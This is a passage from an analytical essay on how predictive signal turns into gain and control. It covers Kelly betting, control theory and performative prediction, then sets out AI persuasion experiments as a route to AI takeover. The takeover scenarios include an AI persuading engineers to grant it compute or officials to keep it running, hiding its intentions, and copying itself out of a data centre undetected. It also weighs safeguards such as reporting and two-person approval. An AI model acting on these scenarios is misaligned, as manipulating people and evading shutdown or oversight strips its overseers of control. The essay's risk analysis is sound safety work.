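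A fairer test than collecting success stories would be to choose 100 stalled prediction problems before anyone knows how new methods will do on them. Researchers could then apply each new generation of AI to all 100 and score it on data collected afterwards. If nearly all the problems showed little improvement through several generations of better models, it would be much more likely that people had already found most of the signal in the available data. If even ten improved as much as protein structure prediction did, sceptics would find that hard to explain.

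## Converting predictive signal into gain and control

The value of a predictive signal depends on which actions the forecaster can take, how often and on what scale, so a whole bit can be worth nothing even though less than a hundredth of a bit can make a gambler rich. Betting is the simplest case because bits convert to money at an exact rate.

### From bits to money

The rate at which predictive signal converts into gain comes from research at Bell Labs. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets the results of ball games over a private wire while other people are still taking bets at even odds. The wire is noisy, so each tip is right only with probability *q*.

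Suppose the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of his capital every time. A correct tip turns each dollar of capital into 1 + *f* dollars, and a wrong one turns it into 1 − *f*. Over many bets, the average number of doublings per bet is

G = *q* log₂(1 + *f*) + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* = 2*q* − 1, which gives

G = 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

The right-hand side is 1 bit minus the entropy that remains once the gambler has the tip, so it equals the mutual information between the tip and the result.

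If the tips are right 55% of the time, the gambler should stake 10% of his capital, and G is 0.0072 bits. That is about as much signal as the 100 coin flips gave about the final toss. His capital then doubles about every 138 rounds. At one round a day, it would double about 26.4 times in ten years, turning $1 into roughly $87 million.

Luck still matters in the short run. After 138 rounds, about a quarter of such gamblers would have less money than they started with. The size of the stake matters even more:

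| Share of capital staked on a 55% tip | Long-run result |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | Doubles every 185 rounds |
| 10% | Doubles every 138 rounds |
| 20% | Hardly changes |
| 30% | Halves every 43 rounds |
| 100% | Ruin at the first wrong tip |

Staking everything each round gives the highest average capital, because the average includes the rare gambler who wins every time. But only about one gambler in 156,000 would survive 20 rounds. Kelly accepts that someone who plays a fixed number of rounds might reasonably prefer another strategy, depending on how much he fears going broke. In a game that never ends, the gambler who stakes 10% each round will almost certainly get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stay ahead.

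The same reasoning covers races with many runners. Suppose a dollar on outcome *x* pays 1/*m*(*x*), where *m*(*x*) is the probability implied by the odds, and the gambler puts a share *b*(*x*) of his capital on each outcome. If *x* happens, his capital grows by a factor of *b*(*x*)/*m*(*x*). His growth rate is the average of log₂ *b*(*x*) − log₂ *m*(*x*), which equals the log loss of the odds minus the log loss of a forecaster who gives the probabilities *b*(*x*). Expected log loss is lowest for the true probabilities, so the gambler should divide his capital according to them, whatever the odds.

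We can use this to calculate how much the advantages in the earlier example of the 90% coin are worth. If other bettors treat the coin as fair, someone who knows its bias doubles her money every 1.9 tosses. If they think heads has an 80% chance, doubling her money takes 19 tosses, and if they also know the bias, her money never grows.

### Why a bit can be worth less

Barron and Cover, in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*, prove that Kelly's rate is the upper limit in any market. Each bit of information can at most double an investor's wealth relative to what it would have been without it. They also give an example in which a bit is worth nothing. One share always keeps its value, while the other falls by either a half or a quarter, with equal probability. Learning the size of the fall in advance provides one bit, but an investor should avoid that share either way.

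Similar cases are common outside finance. A test that shows which of two viruses a patient has may be very informative, but it can't improve treatment if both viruses are treated the same way. If one virus needs a drug that would kill a patient with the other, the same bit of information could save a life.

Fees can also eliminate the value of a signal. If a bookmaker keeps 10% of every payout, a winning dollar returns $1.80 instead of $2. With a tip that is right 55% of the time, each dollar staked then returns 0.55 × 1.80 = $0.99 on average, so the best stake is zero even though the tip contains as much information as before.

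Kelly's exponential growth also requires the gambler to reinvest his winnings. Kelly describes a man whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week. If his tips are right 55% of the time and he bets at even odds, he gains an average of 10 cents a week, or $52 in ten years. He should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. Many uses of prediction are similarly limited because the size of the opportunity is fixed. A better forecast of tomorrow's rain may save a farmer some of this year's hay, but he can't reinvest the saving to gain more from the same forecast.

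A signal is also worth less to someone who already has part of the information it carries. Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2009), in *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing*, analyse two horses that race each other repeatedly. Suppose the last winner wins again 90% of the time, and a tipster is right 80% of the time. The tips would be worth 0.28 bits per race to someone who knew nothing else. By the paper's formula, the tips add only 0.10 bits for a gambler who has followed the earlier races. Tomorrow's tip would also help to identify today's winner, because the same horse usually wins on both days, but it arrives too late to bet on. Permuter and colleagues show that the gain therefore depends on directed information, which counts only what the gambler knows when each bet closes. For shares, directed information gives only an upper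 limit on the gain, as in Barron and Cover's result.

### Many small bets

Investors rarely have one coin that they can toss again and again. They usually make many different bets at once. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, sets out a rule for this case that Richard Grinold proposed in 1989:

IR = IC × √BR

IR, the information ratio, is an investor's average return above a benchmark, divided by the volatility of that excess return. IC is the correlation between the investor's forecasts and the outcomes, and BR, or breadth, is the number of independent bets per year. Expected gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number, so more bets raise the ratio of expected gain to luck.

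If the correlation is 0.05, the R² is only 0.0025. An investor who makes one bet a year at this correlation has an information ratio of 0.05 and beats the benchmark in about 52% of years. With 400 independent bets a year, the ratio is 1 and the investor beats the benchmark in about 84% of years, an advantage that someone who looked only at the R² would probably miss.

The bets have to be independent, though, and they often aren't. If the results of any two bets have a correlation of 0.05, then 400 of them reduce luck only as much as 19 independent ones:

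400 / (1 + 399 × 0.05) ≈ 19

The information ratio drops from 1 to about 0.22, and more bets of the same kind would hardly raise it. CFA Institute's *Technical Appendix to Analysis of Active Portfolio Management* gives the same formula for breadth but also adjusts the measure of skill upwards. The two adjustments can cancel out if the investor only predicts which stocks will do better than others. She can then buy some and sell others, so their common movements make no difference.

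Hedging doesn't help when the forecasting method itself has good and bad months. Menchero reports a result by Zhuanxin Ding and Douglas Martin that the information ratio cannot exceed the average skill divided by its variability over time. If skill, measured by the monthly correlation, averages 0.05 but typically varies by 0.10, the monthly information ratio cannot exceed 0.5, even with infinitely many shares.

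More bets of the same quality are also hard to find. *How many independent bets are there?* argues that people misuse Grinold's rule when they assume that skill stays constant as the number of bets grows. An expert on South African banks who adds Japanese shipping companies to her portfolio has more bets, but she may know nothing about shipping. Constraints lower the ratio further. For example, a fund that isn't allowed to bet against a share can't fully use a forecast that its price will fall. *Estimation Error and the 'Fundamental Law of Active Management'* (2020) reports simulations in which investment strategies designed around the rule were often unreliable and self-defeating. The rule seems more useful for explaining why weak signals can be valuable than for predicting what a particular investor will earn.

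*Financial Epiplexity* combines Kelly's and Grinold's approaches to estimate how much signal a given performance requires. An investor whose annual return is three times its volatility, an exceptional record, needs an information advantage of only about 0.026 bits per trading day. A ratio of six requires about 0.10 bits. The paper suggests rejecting any claimed trading strategy that would need more bits than its data contain. The test is sensible in principle, but it depends on a very uncertain estimate of the signal in market data.

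The same paper models how rivals erode an advantage. Every trade leaks some of the trader's information into the price, and in the model a steady pace of trading leaks the least. Traders who use similar forecasts can hurt each other even if all the forecasts are good, because when one has to sell in a hurry, the price falls for the others. If the remaining signal falls exponentially as rivals gain computing power, the time it takes to halve depends on how quickly rivals improve and how much computation the pattern takes to find, but not on how strong the signal was at first. A weak pattern that is hard to find could therefore outlast a strong, obvious one. That would favour a superintelligence over human traders, but the paper assumes the exponential decline and doesn't test it on market data.

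### What control requires

A gambler can profit from predicting a race without influencing it. But most agents want to change what happens, and for that they need suitable actions as well as information.

In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, described the need for enough different actions in his law of requisite variety. Suppose the temperature outside a house can take any of 12 values, from 0 to 11 degrees, and the heater has three settings, which add 0, 4 or 8 degrees. The best controller uses the highest setting when it is 0–3 degrees outside, the middle one at 4–7 degrees and the lowest at 8–11. This keeps the indoor temperature at one of four values, from 8 to 11 degrees. No controller could do better with this heater, even with a perfect weather forecast, because three responses cannot reduce 12 possibilities to fewer than 12/3 = 4. In bits,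 the heater can remove at most log₂ 3, or 1.6, of the 3.6 bits of uncertainty.

(The law assumes that a single response can't turn different disturbances into the same result. A heater with a built-in thermostat breaks this assumption.)

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), derive a similar limit on the value of observation. They compare a controller that acts without looking at the system with one that looks first. If the first can reduce the system's entropy by at most ΔH_open, the second can reduce it by at most

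ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state and what the controller observes. Each bit of observation therefore buys at most one extra bit of control.

A television remote illustrates both terms. Suppose the television is equally likely to be on or off, and you want it off. If the remote has a single button that switches between on and off, pressing it without looking leaves those odds unchanged, so you need one bit of observation to remove the one bit of uncertainty. If you can judge correctly 90% of the time whether the television is on, you gain 0.53 bits, and the television ends up off 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If the remote has a separate off button, you can turn the television off without looking.

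A forecaster who can't predict a system may still be able to control it with a powerful enough action. For example, vibrating a pendulum's pivot fast enough keeps it upright, without any need to forecast how it will swing. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee control either, since an astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second but can't prevent it.

Touchette and Lloyd point out that reducing entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. For example, a driver who holds a car steady in the wrong lane has reduced the uncertainty about its position, but the car is still in the wrong place.

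### Keeping up with growing errors

The data-rate theorem, which several control theorists proved in the early 2000s, gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to contain errors that keep growing. The error in a pinball's position grows fivefold at every step, so a controller that knows the position to within 1 cm needs log₂ 5, or about 2.3, new bits to know it that well one step later. It must then correct the ball's course. If it receives fewer bits per step, its uncertainty keeps growing. With 2 bits, the uncertainty grows by a quarter at each step and reaches about 87 cm after twenty steps. With 3 bits, it shrinks until something else, such as noise, limits it.

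If errors grow in several independent directions, the theorem requires the sum of the bits for each direction. The total can still be small by modern communications standards. A system with a million directions in which errors double every day needs a million bits a day, which is less than most phones use to store one photograph. Placing enough sensors and building machines that can push in all those directions would probably be much harder than transmitting the bits.

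Control can continue far beyond the forecast horizon. Predicting a pinball's position to within 2 cm after 100 bounces would require a starting error of about 10⁻⁷² m, far below any physical limit on measurement. A controller who could measure and correct the ball at every bounce would need only 2.3 new bits of information each time, and no measurement would have to be more precise than about half a centimetre. Prediction and control both require 232 bits in total over the 100 bounces, but the controller can collect them along the way.

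This works only if the correction is strong enough and arrives in time. Suppose the largest possible push moves the ball by 4 cm per step. An error of 1 cm grows to 5 cm, and the push brings it back to 1 cm. But an error of 1.1 cm becomes 1.5 cm after the push, then 3.5 cm after the next, and the controller loses the ball however well it can predict the motion. Delay has a similar effect, because if a measurement takes two steps to arrive, its error has already grown 25-fold.

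### Steering with small nudges

In a chaotic system, a small push at the right moment can have a large effect. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke used this fact in 1990 to show how to stabilise such systems without much force. Touchette and Lloyd analyse their method with the equation

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* *x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ)

When *r* is 3.9, the values jump chaotically between about 0.1 and 0.975. One value, about 0.7436, would repeat forever if the system hit it exactly, but any error grows 1.9-fold at each step. The controller waits until *x* comes close to this value, then adjusts *r* slightly to cancel the next error.

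Suppose *x* reaches 0.7470, an error of 0.0034. Without a correction, the next value would be 0.7371, almost doubling the error. If the controller raises *r* from 3.9 to 3.934 for one step, the next value is 0.7435, and the error shrinks to 0.0001. This change of less than 1% in *r* stops the chaos, and much smaller corrections can then keep it from returning.

The controller needs to know how the system behaves near the target, but it doesn't need to predict the path that leads there. It may have to wait a hundred steps or so for the system to come near it. Later in 1990, William Ditto and colleagues used the method to stabilise the chaotic bending of a magnetic ribbon in a laboratory.

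Touchette and Lloyd's bound applies here too. If errors grow by a factor of 2^λ per step and every available action leaves the system chaotic, the controller must gain at least λ bits per step. For the 1.9-fold growth in the example, the minimum is 0.93 bits per step. In their simulations, the actual method used more than this minimum.

High-dimensional systems are much harder to steer, but control can be useful without stabilising the whole system. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies the same ideas to reducing drag in turbulent flow along a wall. Sensors measure the flow near the wall, and the controller pushes fluid in the opposite direction at the wall, which can help even without a forecast of every eddy.

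In the LessWrong discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay on chaos, one commenter proposed calling chaotic systems "steerable systems", because someone who knows the state precisely enough can guide them with a very weak influence. Another replied that steering becomes much harder if other agents are watching, because they can correct small disturbances with far less intelligence than it took to plan them, as long as they react quickly. The other agents can also base their decisions on random numbers that the controller can't predict or influence.

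Both points seem right. A chain of events that starts with a single nudge and runs for months is implausible in a chaotic world, and opponents make it more so. A controller who can keep observing and nudging is in a much stronger position. But repeated interventions are easier to notice, and control ends when someone cuts the connection.

### Plans that allow for failure

Most human plans also succeed because people correct them along the way. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, each of which works 90% of the time. If every step must work the first time, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If the agent notices each failure and can retry the step once with the same chance of success, both attempts fail only 1% of the time, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The agent is no better at predicting the outcome of any attempt, and it needs only about two extra attempts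 on average.

The improvement depends on the agent noticing failures, the second attempt being independent of the first, and failures doing no lasting damage. The table shows what happens when each of these assumptions is partly false.

| Conditions for the twenty steps | Chance that the plan succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| No retries | 12% |
| One retry, with all three assumptions true | 82% |
| One retry, but the agent notices only half of its failures | 32% |
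| One retry, but half of all failures come from obstacles that a retry can't remove | 34% |
| One retry, but a fifth of all failures end the plan | 57% |

More retries don't solve these problems. In the last row, even unlimited retries would raise the chance of success to only 64%, because each attempt carries a 2% risk of ending the plan.

Software development comes close to meeting the assumptions. A programmer can run a test, see an error message and restore the previous version in seconds. But a surgeon often can't undo a mistake, and a government may not learn for ten years that an education policy has failed. Opponents also make retries less valuable, as when a burglar sets off an alarm and makes the second attempt harder than the first.

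A good planner can also choose a route with fewer unpredictable steps or a better chance of recovery. Another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay suggested that people wouldn't need a superintelligence to predict unpredictable things, because they could ask it for plans that don't rely on such predictions. Whether such a plan exists depends on the goal. A company can prepare for an election by making one plan for each possible winner, but a candidate who wants to win still depends on the result.

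### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast may change events through other people's actions as well as the forecaster's own. If a trusted analyst announces that a bank will fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure. If a traffic app predicts a jam on one road, drivers may take another, and the jam may never form.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues analyzed this effect mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a forecasting model performatively stable if it is still the best model for the data that result from using it. Suppose the delay on a road would be 30 minutes without a forecast, and each minute of predicted delay keeps enough drivers away to cut the actual delay by half a minute. A forecast of 20 minutes is then stable, because it produces a delay of 30 − 10 = 20 minutes. If the app first predicts 30 minutes and then always predicts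 the last delay, the delays are 15, 22.5, 18.75 and so on, settling at 20.

If drivers react more strongly, the forecasts may never settle. Suppose the delay without a forecast is 50 minutes, and each minute of predicted delay cuts the actual delay by 1.5 minutes. A forecast of 20 would still be correct, but if the app starts at 21 and uses each delay as its next forecast, the delays are 18.5, 22.25 and 16.6, each further from 20 than the last. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the world responds weakly enough to the model, under certain conditions on how the model measures error.

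A stable forecast can be accurate and still do harm. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Its forecast then looks more accurate than it would have if the bank had charged the ordinary rate. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy could even benefit from pushing people towards outcomes that are easy to predict. In such cases, we can't infer from high accuracy how predictable the outcome was before the forecaster influenced it.

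Agents can also make their surroundings more predictable on purpose. People respond to uncertain weather by building roofs, reservoirs and greenhouses as well as by improving forecasts. If the temperature typically varies by 8 degrees outdoors but by only 1 degree in a greenhouse, the greenhouse has removed about 3 bits of uncertainty, assuming both follow bell curves. Similarly, a train driver doesn't have to predict whether the train ahead will swerve, because the rails fix its path.

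An agent with the power to rebuild a domain can make it more predictable, so estimates based on the domain as it is now can be far too low. A machine that can't reliably pick up objects in a cluttered kitchen may work almost perfectly in a factory where every part arrives in the same position. But factories cost money to build, and people may refuse to have their homes or cities rearranged to suit a machine. Uniform surroundings can also fail all at once. A field of genetically identical potatoes grows more predictably than a mixed one, but a single blight can kill every plant.

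## A worked case: how far people can be persuaded

Many scenarios in which an AI takes control depend on persuasion. For example, the AI has to talk an engineer into giving it access to more computers, or an official into leaving it switched on. To estimate the ceiling on persuasion, we first have to choose a target, which is the behavior the persuader wants to change. A woman may tell a survey that she supports a policy but vote against it, or donate to a charity once and never again. Controlling her actions for years would be much harder, and success at one of these targets doesn't show that the others are achievable. The information set here is what the persuader knows about her, and the horizon is how long the effect has to last.

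### Votes

Political campaigns have spent decades trying to change how people vote, mostly without measurable success. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 field experiments from US general elections and adds nine new ones. In both sets, the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate was zero.

Some voters may be persuadable even if most are not, so an average effect of zero doesn't set an upper limit on persuasion. The textbook site PoliSciData lists two exceptions from the same paper. Campaigns had some effect when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. They also had an effect long before election day, but it tended to fade. The Scholars Strategy Network (2017) describes how the organisation Working America ran early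 experiments to find which voters responded, then concentrated on them. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition.

Chatbots have changed how people say they will vote. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested this before recent elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to PCtipp's *KI-Chatbots können Wahlen stark beeinflussen*, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of television-style ads tested in earlier elections. One that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show* reports that about one in 25 American participants changed their stated vote, as did about one in ten in Canada and Poland. Rand cautions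 that stated intentions aren't the same as votes, and only a third of the American effect remained after a month.

Outside paid experiments, few people talk to a campaign's chatbot. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a Democratic firm says it sent over 3 million messages before the 2026 midterm elections and got about 35,000 conversations, a response rate of 1.2%. If one in 25 of those people changed their vote, that would yield 1,400 votes, or one for every 2,100 messages. That could decide a close local race but not most elections.

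Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of persuading one voter, including the cost of getting people's attention. They put it at $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods, but thought ordinary methods were much easier to scale.

### Stated opinions

The chatbots in that 2025 study were about as persuasive as real campaign ads, but newer ones do better. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, talking to a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, while watching a campaign video raised it by 14. But the video lasted at most a minute, so the chatbots probably also had more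 time to persuade.

The largest experiments so far come from a group at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions about 12 points further than in a control group.

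A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Participants exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader about one of ten policies, typically for 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

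| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Even so, none of the 275 people assessed individually in the first two experiments did better than the AI.

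The AI's main advantage seems to be speed. It replied within a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to about the same length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7). So there is little sign that the AI understood people better than the debaters did.

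Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, 2,782 of the participants rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues haven't tested this. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. Suppose the AI talks to someone every month, each conversation adds 13 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift remains by the next one. The shift would level off at about 22 points just after each conversation and 9 points just before. That is a large change, but it requires continued access to the person, and later conversations may work less well than the first.

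### Signatures and donations

Getting people to act is different from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI beforehand raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

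The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the AI to argue with facts about the issue was very effective at changing opinions, but it increased signatures by only 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. A strategy that let the AI combine all the others increased them by 23.7 points. Across the 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was only 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the experiment doesn't establish that the two effects are unrelated.

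The AI changed opinions mostly among people who disagreed with the petition, but the signatures it gained came mostly from people who already supported it. Getting supporters to sign something they have no objection to is much easier than getting an engineer to break her employer's security rules.

The gap between AI and human persuaders was larger for donations. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. However, the canvassers normally work face to face, and £1 is a small amount. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

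### Signs of a ceiling

Persuasion would be approaching a ceiling if larger models, better training and more personal data all stopped helping. The 2025 experiments tested all three. Across all the models, ten times as much training computation was associated with a persuasive effect 1.6 points larger, with no clear sign of levelling off. At that rate, though, doubling a 13-point effect would take over 100 million times as much computation.

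Larger commercial models were not reliably more persuasive, perhaps because their developers trained them differently after the initial training on text. This later training can matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, as much as we would expect a 160-fold increase in computation to add. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, but added less than one point to the commercial models on average.

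They estimated that the best combination of everything they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. These figures are lower bounds on what is possible, since they cover only methods that existed in early 2025. The newer models in the comparison with debaters moved opinions by about 13 points, which is only weak evidence that progress has slowed, because the issues and participants were different.

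Reading speed could limit how much an AI gains by making more claims. In the comparison with debaters, the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes roughly eight minutes to read. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. If tripling the claims again added another 4 points but also tripled the word count, the participant would have to read for about 24 minutes. A more intelligent system might avoid this limit by finding better arguments. Current AI showed no sign of this when it had to write as briefly as a person, but its tie with the debaters doesn't prove that nobody could do better, just as a tie between forecasters doesn't prove that nobody could forecast better.

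Knowing about the individual added surprisingly little to persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some also learned from data on age, gender and politics. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one. Even without this data, a chatbot learns about the person from her replies, so the 0.4 points measure only what the extra data contributed. The experiments didn't test an AI that had years of someone's private messages or had first become her friend, so the value of that kind of knowledge remains unknown.

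Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to support its arguments with facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when it argued with facts. More likely, an AI pushed to produce many claims gets more of them wrong. Participants in the comparison with debaters hardly noticed the false claims, as the share of them barely correlated with participants' sense that the other side had lied.

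More facts don't make every model more persuasive. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same instruction to argue with facts, its persuasive effect fell from 17 percentage points to 13.

### Does chaos in the brain limit manipulation?

AI Impacts argues that chaos in the brain may limit how far a superintelligence could persuade people. A superintelligence might try to manipulate someone by simulating her brain, testing thousands of messages on the simulation and sending her the one that worked best. But if tiny disturbances in the brain can grow within a second, even the best possible simulation would soon behave differently from her. For the same reason, an image or sentence designed to trigger one exact response would probably fail. The best way to predict people might then be to imagine oneself in their place, as people already do. A superintelligence could be better at this than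 people are, but perhaps not by much.

The argument has a serious weakness, because a persuader only needs to know which responses are likely. None of the AIs in these experiments simulated a brain, yet AI beat the human persuaders on all ten policies and in 45 of the 49 groups of participants compared. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, chose 60 issues on which chatbots had been relatively persuasive in the 2025 experiments, and found that a newer chatbot moved opinions on them by 12.6 points. So people's average responses can be stable even if nobody can predict what one brain will do next.

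A persuader can also try many people. If each person has a 1% chance of agreeing to a request, asking 300 of them gives a 95% chance that at least one agrees. And a persuader can adjust after every reply, so it doesn't have to plan the whole conversation in advance.

Chaos probably matters more when the AI needs a particular person to do a particular thing at a particular moment, because it can't try hundreds of other people instead and may get only one attempt.

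AI Impacts suggests looking at the most effective brainwashing people have managed, but hadn't done so when it published the argument. The historical record supports its view that lasting control is difficult. In the Korean War, Chinese captors put American prisoners through months of political indoctrination. Of the several thousand who survived, 21 refused to go home, and most of those later returned. In 1979 the sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who attended British workshops run by the Unification Church, which many people accused of brainwashing. About 90% didn't join, and most of those who did left within a few years.

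These cases show what people have achieved, so they can't tell us the most a superintelligence could achieve. An AI could talk to millions of people every day for years, which no captor or preacher could do. But the captors controlled their prisoners' food, sleep and company, and an AI on a phone doesn't. There is strong evidence that AI can shift opinions and prompt small actions, but hardly any on whether it could gain lasting control of a particular person.

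### What protects people

In most of these experiments the AI argued unopposed, while voters in a real campaign hear from both sides. That may be one reason campaign contact has so little effect on average. People can also use AI to check claims or argue the opposite case. This protection is weaker if both sides depend on the same company. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the company can decide which positions its models will argue for.

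Distrust helps people resist persuasion if they know what the AI is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot. Opinions moved by 12.6 points among people who got no warning and 13.1 points among those who saw a label saying that the content was AI-generated. The label probably made no difference because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

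Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them therefore halved the effect but didn't remove it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that disclosure may work less well once people get used to it, and that it only works if the campaign tells the truth. An AI trying to take control would be very unlikely to disclose its intentions, and people may be least suspicious of an assistant that has given them good advice for years.

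Institutions can protect people who are individually persuadable. Suppose again that each person has a 1% chance of agreeing to the AI's request, but each person who refuses has a 5% chance of reporting the request. If one report is enough to stop the AI, its chance of success drops from near certainty to about 17%, however many people it can contact.

Requiring two people to approve an action helps too. If each would wrongly agree 1% of the time, independently of the other, both will do so once in 10,000 attempts on average. But if both ask the same AI for advice before they decide, their mistakes are no longer independent, and the second approval may add very little protection.

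## Judging the step from limited signal to limited power

Persuasion is only one route to power, so we can't use a ceiling on persuasion to judge what an AI could achieve by hacking or designing weapons. To claim in general that limited signal means limited power, we would need some way to combine results from many domains. The simplest would be to add up the signal in the whole world, but that total would be nearly useless even if someone could calculate it.

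### Why a worldwide total wouldn't help

The number of bits in a signal measures how much uncertainty it resolves, which can have little to do with how important it is. If two accurate thermometers hang side by side, we can predict one reading from the other. Switching both from whole degrees to thousandths of a degree adds about ten bits of predictable signal to every reading, but wouldn't change anyone's decision about what to wear. A single bit about whether a new virus can spread between people could be worth more than that extra precision on every thermometer in the world. A worldwide total of predictable bits would consist almost entirely of trivia, and it would keep growing as measurements became finer.

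We can't add up the bits, either. Suppose two neighbouring towns each have a 50% chance of rain, and their weather is the same on 90% of days. A perfect forecast for either town provides 1 bit, but perfect forecasts for both provide only 1.47 bits, because most of the second forecast repeats the first. Signals can also provide more information together than the sum of what they provide separately. If a safe's combination is the last two digits of the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 99, knowing one number provides no information about the combination, but knowing both reveals it. A total would therefore depend on who holds which data, as well as on which outcomes we count.

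Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence combines performance across environments into one number, but it weights environments by how simple they are, not by how much is at stake in them. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski write that they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Genewein and colleagues mention that one could limit the average to tasks of current and future human interest. Someone would then have to choose the tasks and decide how much each one matters.

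### Three substitutes

The most modest substitute is a table of tasks, with the best performance so far and the estimated ceiling for each. For predicting height from DNA, it would list an R² of 0.4 and a ceiling of about 0.8. For weather forecasts, it would list nine or ten days and a ceiling of fifteen or more. Every entry stays in its own units, so readers can check it against the original study. But we can't tell from the table whether five more days of weather forecasts would bring more power than a better prediction of height. The table would also contain mostly tasks with good data, like predicting height, and few with hardly any, like winning a war.

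Another option is to weight each task by its stakes. Suppose a fruit grower can cover her trees on a cold night for $1,000 or risk losing $5,000 of fruit to frost, which comes on 30% of those nights. Without a forecast, she should always cover them. With a perfect forecast, she would cover them only on frosty nights, at an average cost of $300 a night. If the real forecast predicts 90% of frosts and gives a false alarm on 10% of the other nights, she spends an average of $340 on covers and loses $150 to missed frosts, or $490 in all. That forecast already saves her $510 a night, and the headroom is worth the further $190 a perfect forecast would save.

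We can't simply add up such figures over millions of decisions, because the decisions interact. If either of two drugs would cure a patient, adding their separate values counts the same life twice. In markets, one trader's gain is largely another's loss. The sum would also probably depend mostly on a few rare decisions about wars and pandemics, which are the decisions we know least about.

For questions about power, the most useful substitute is the best performance possible on one stated objective. For example, we could try to estimate the best chance an AI in a company's data centre could have of copying itself to outside computers and running there undetected for a year. We could then compare this with the best chance a team of human experts would have in its place.

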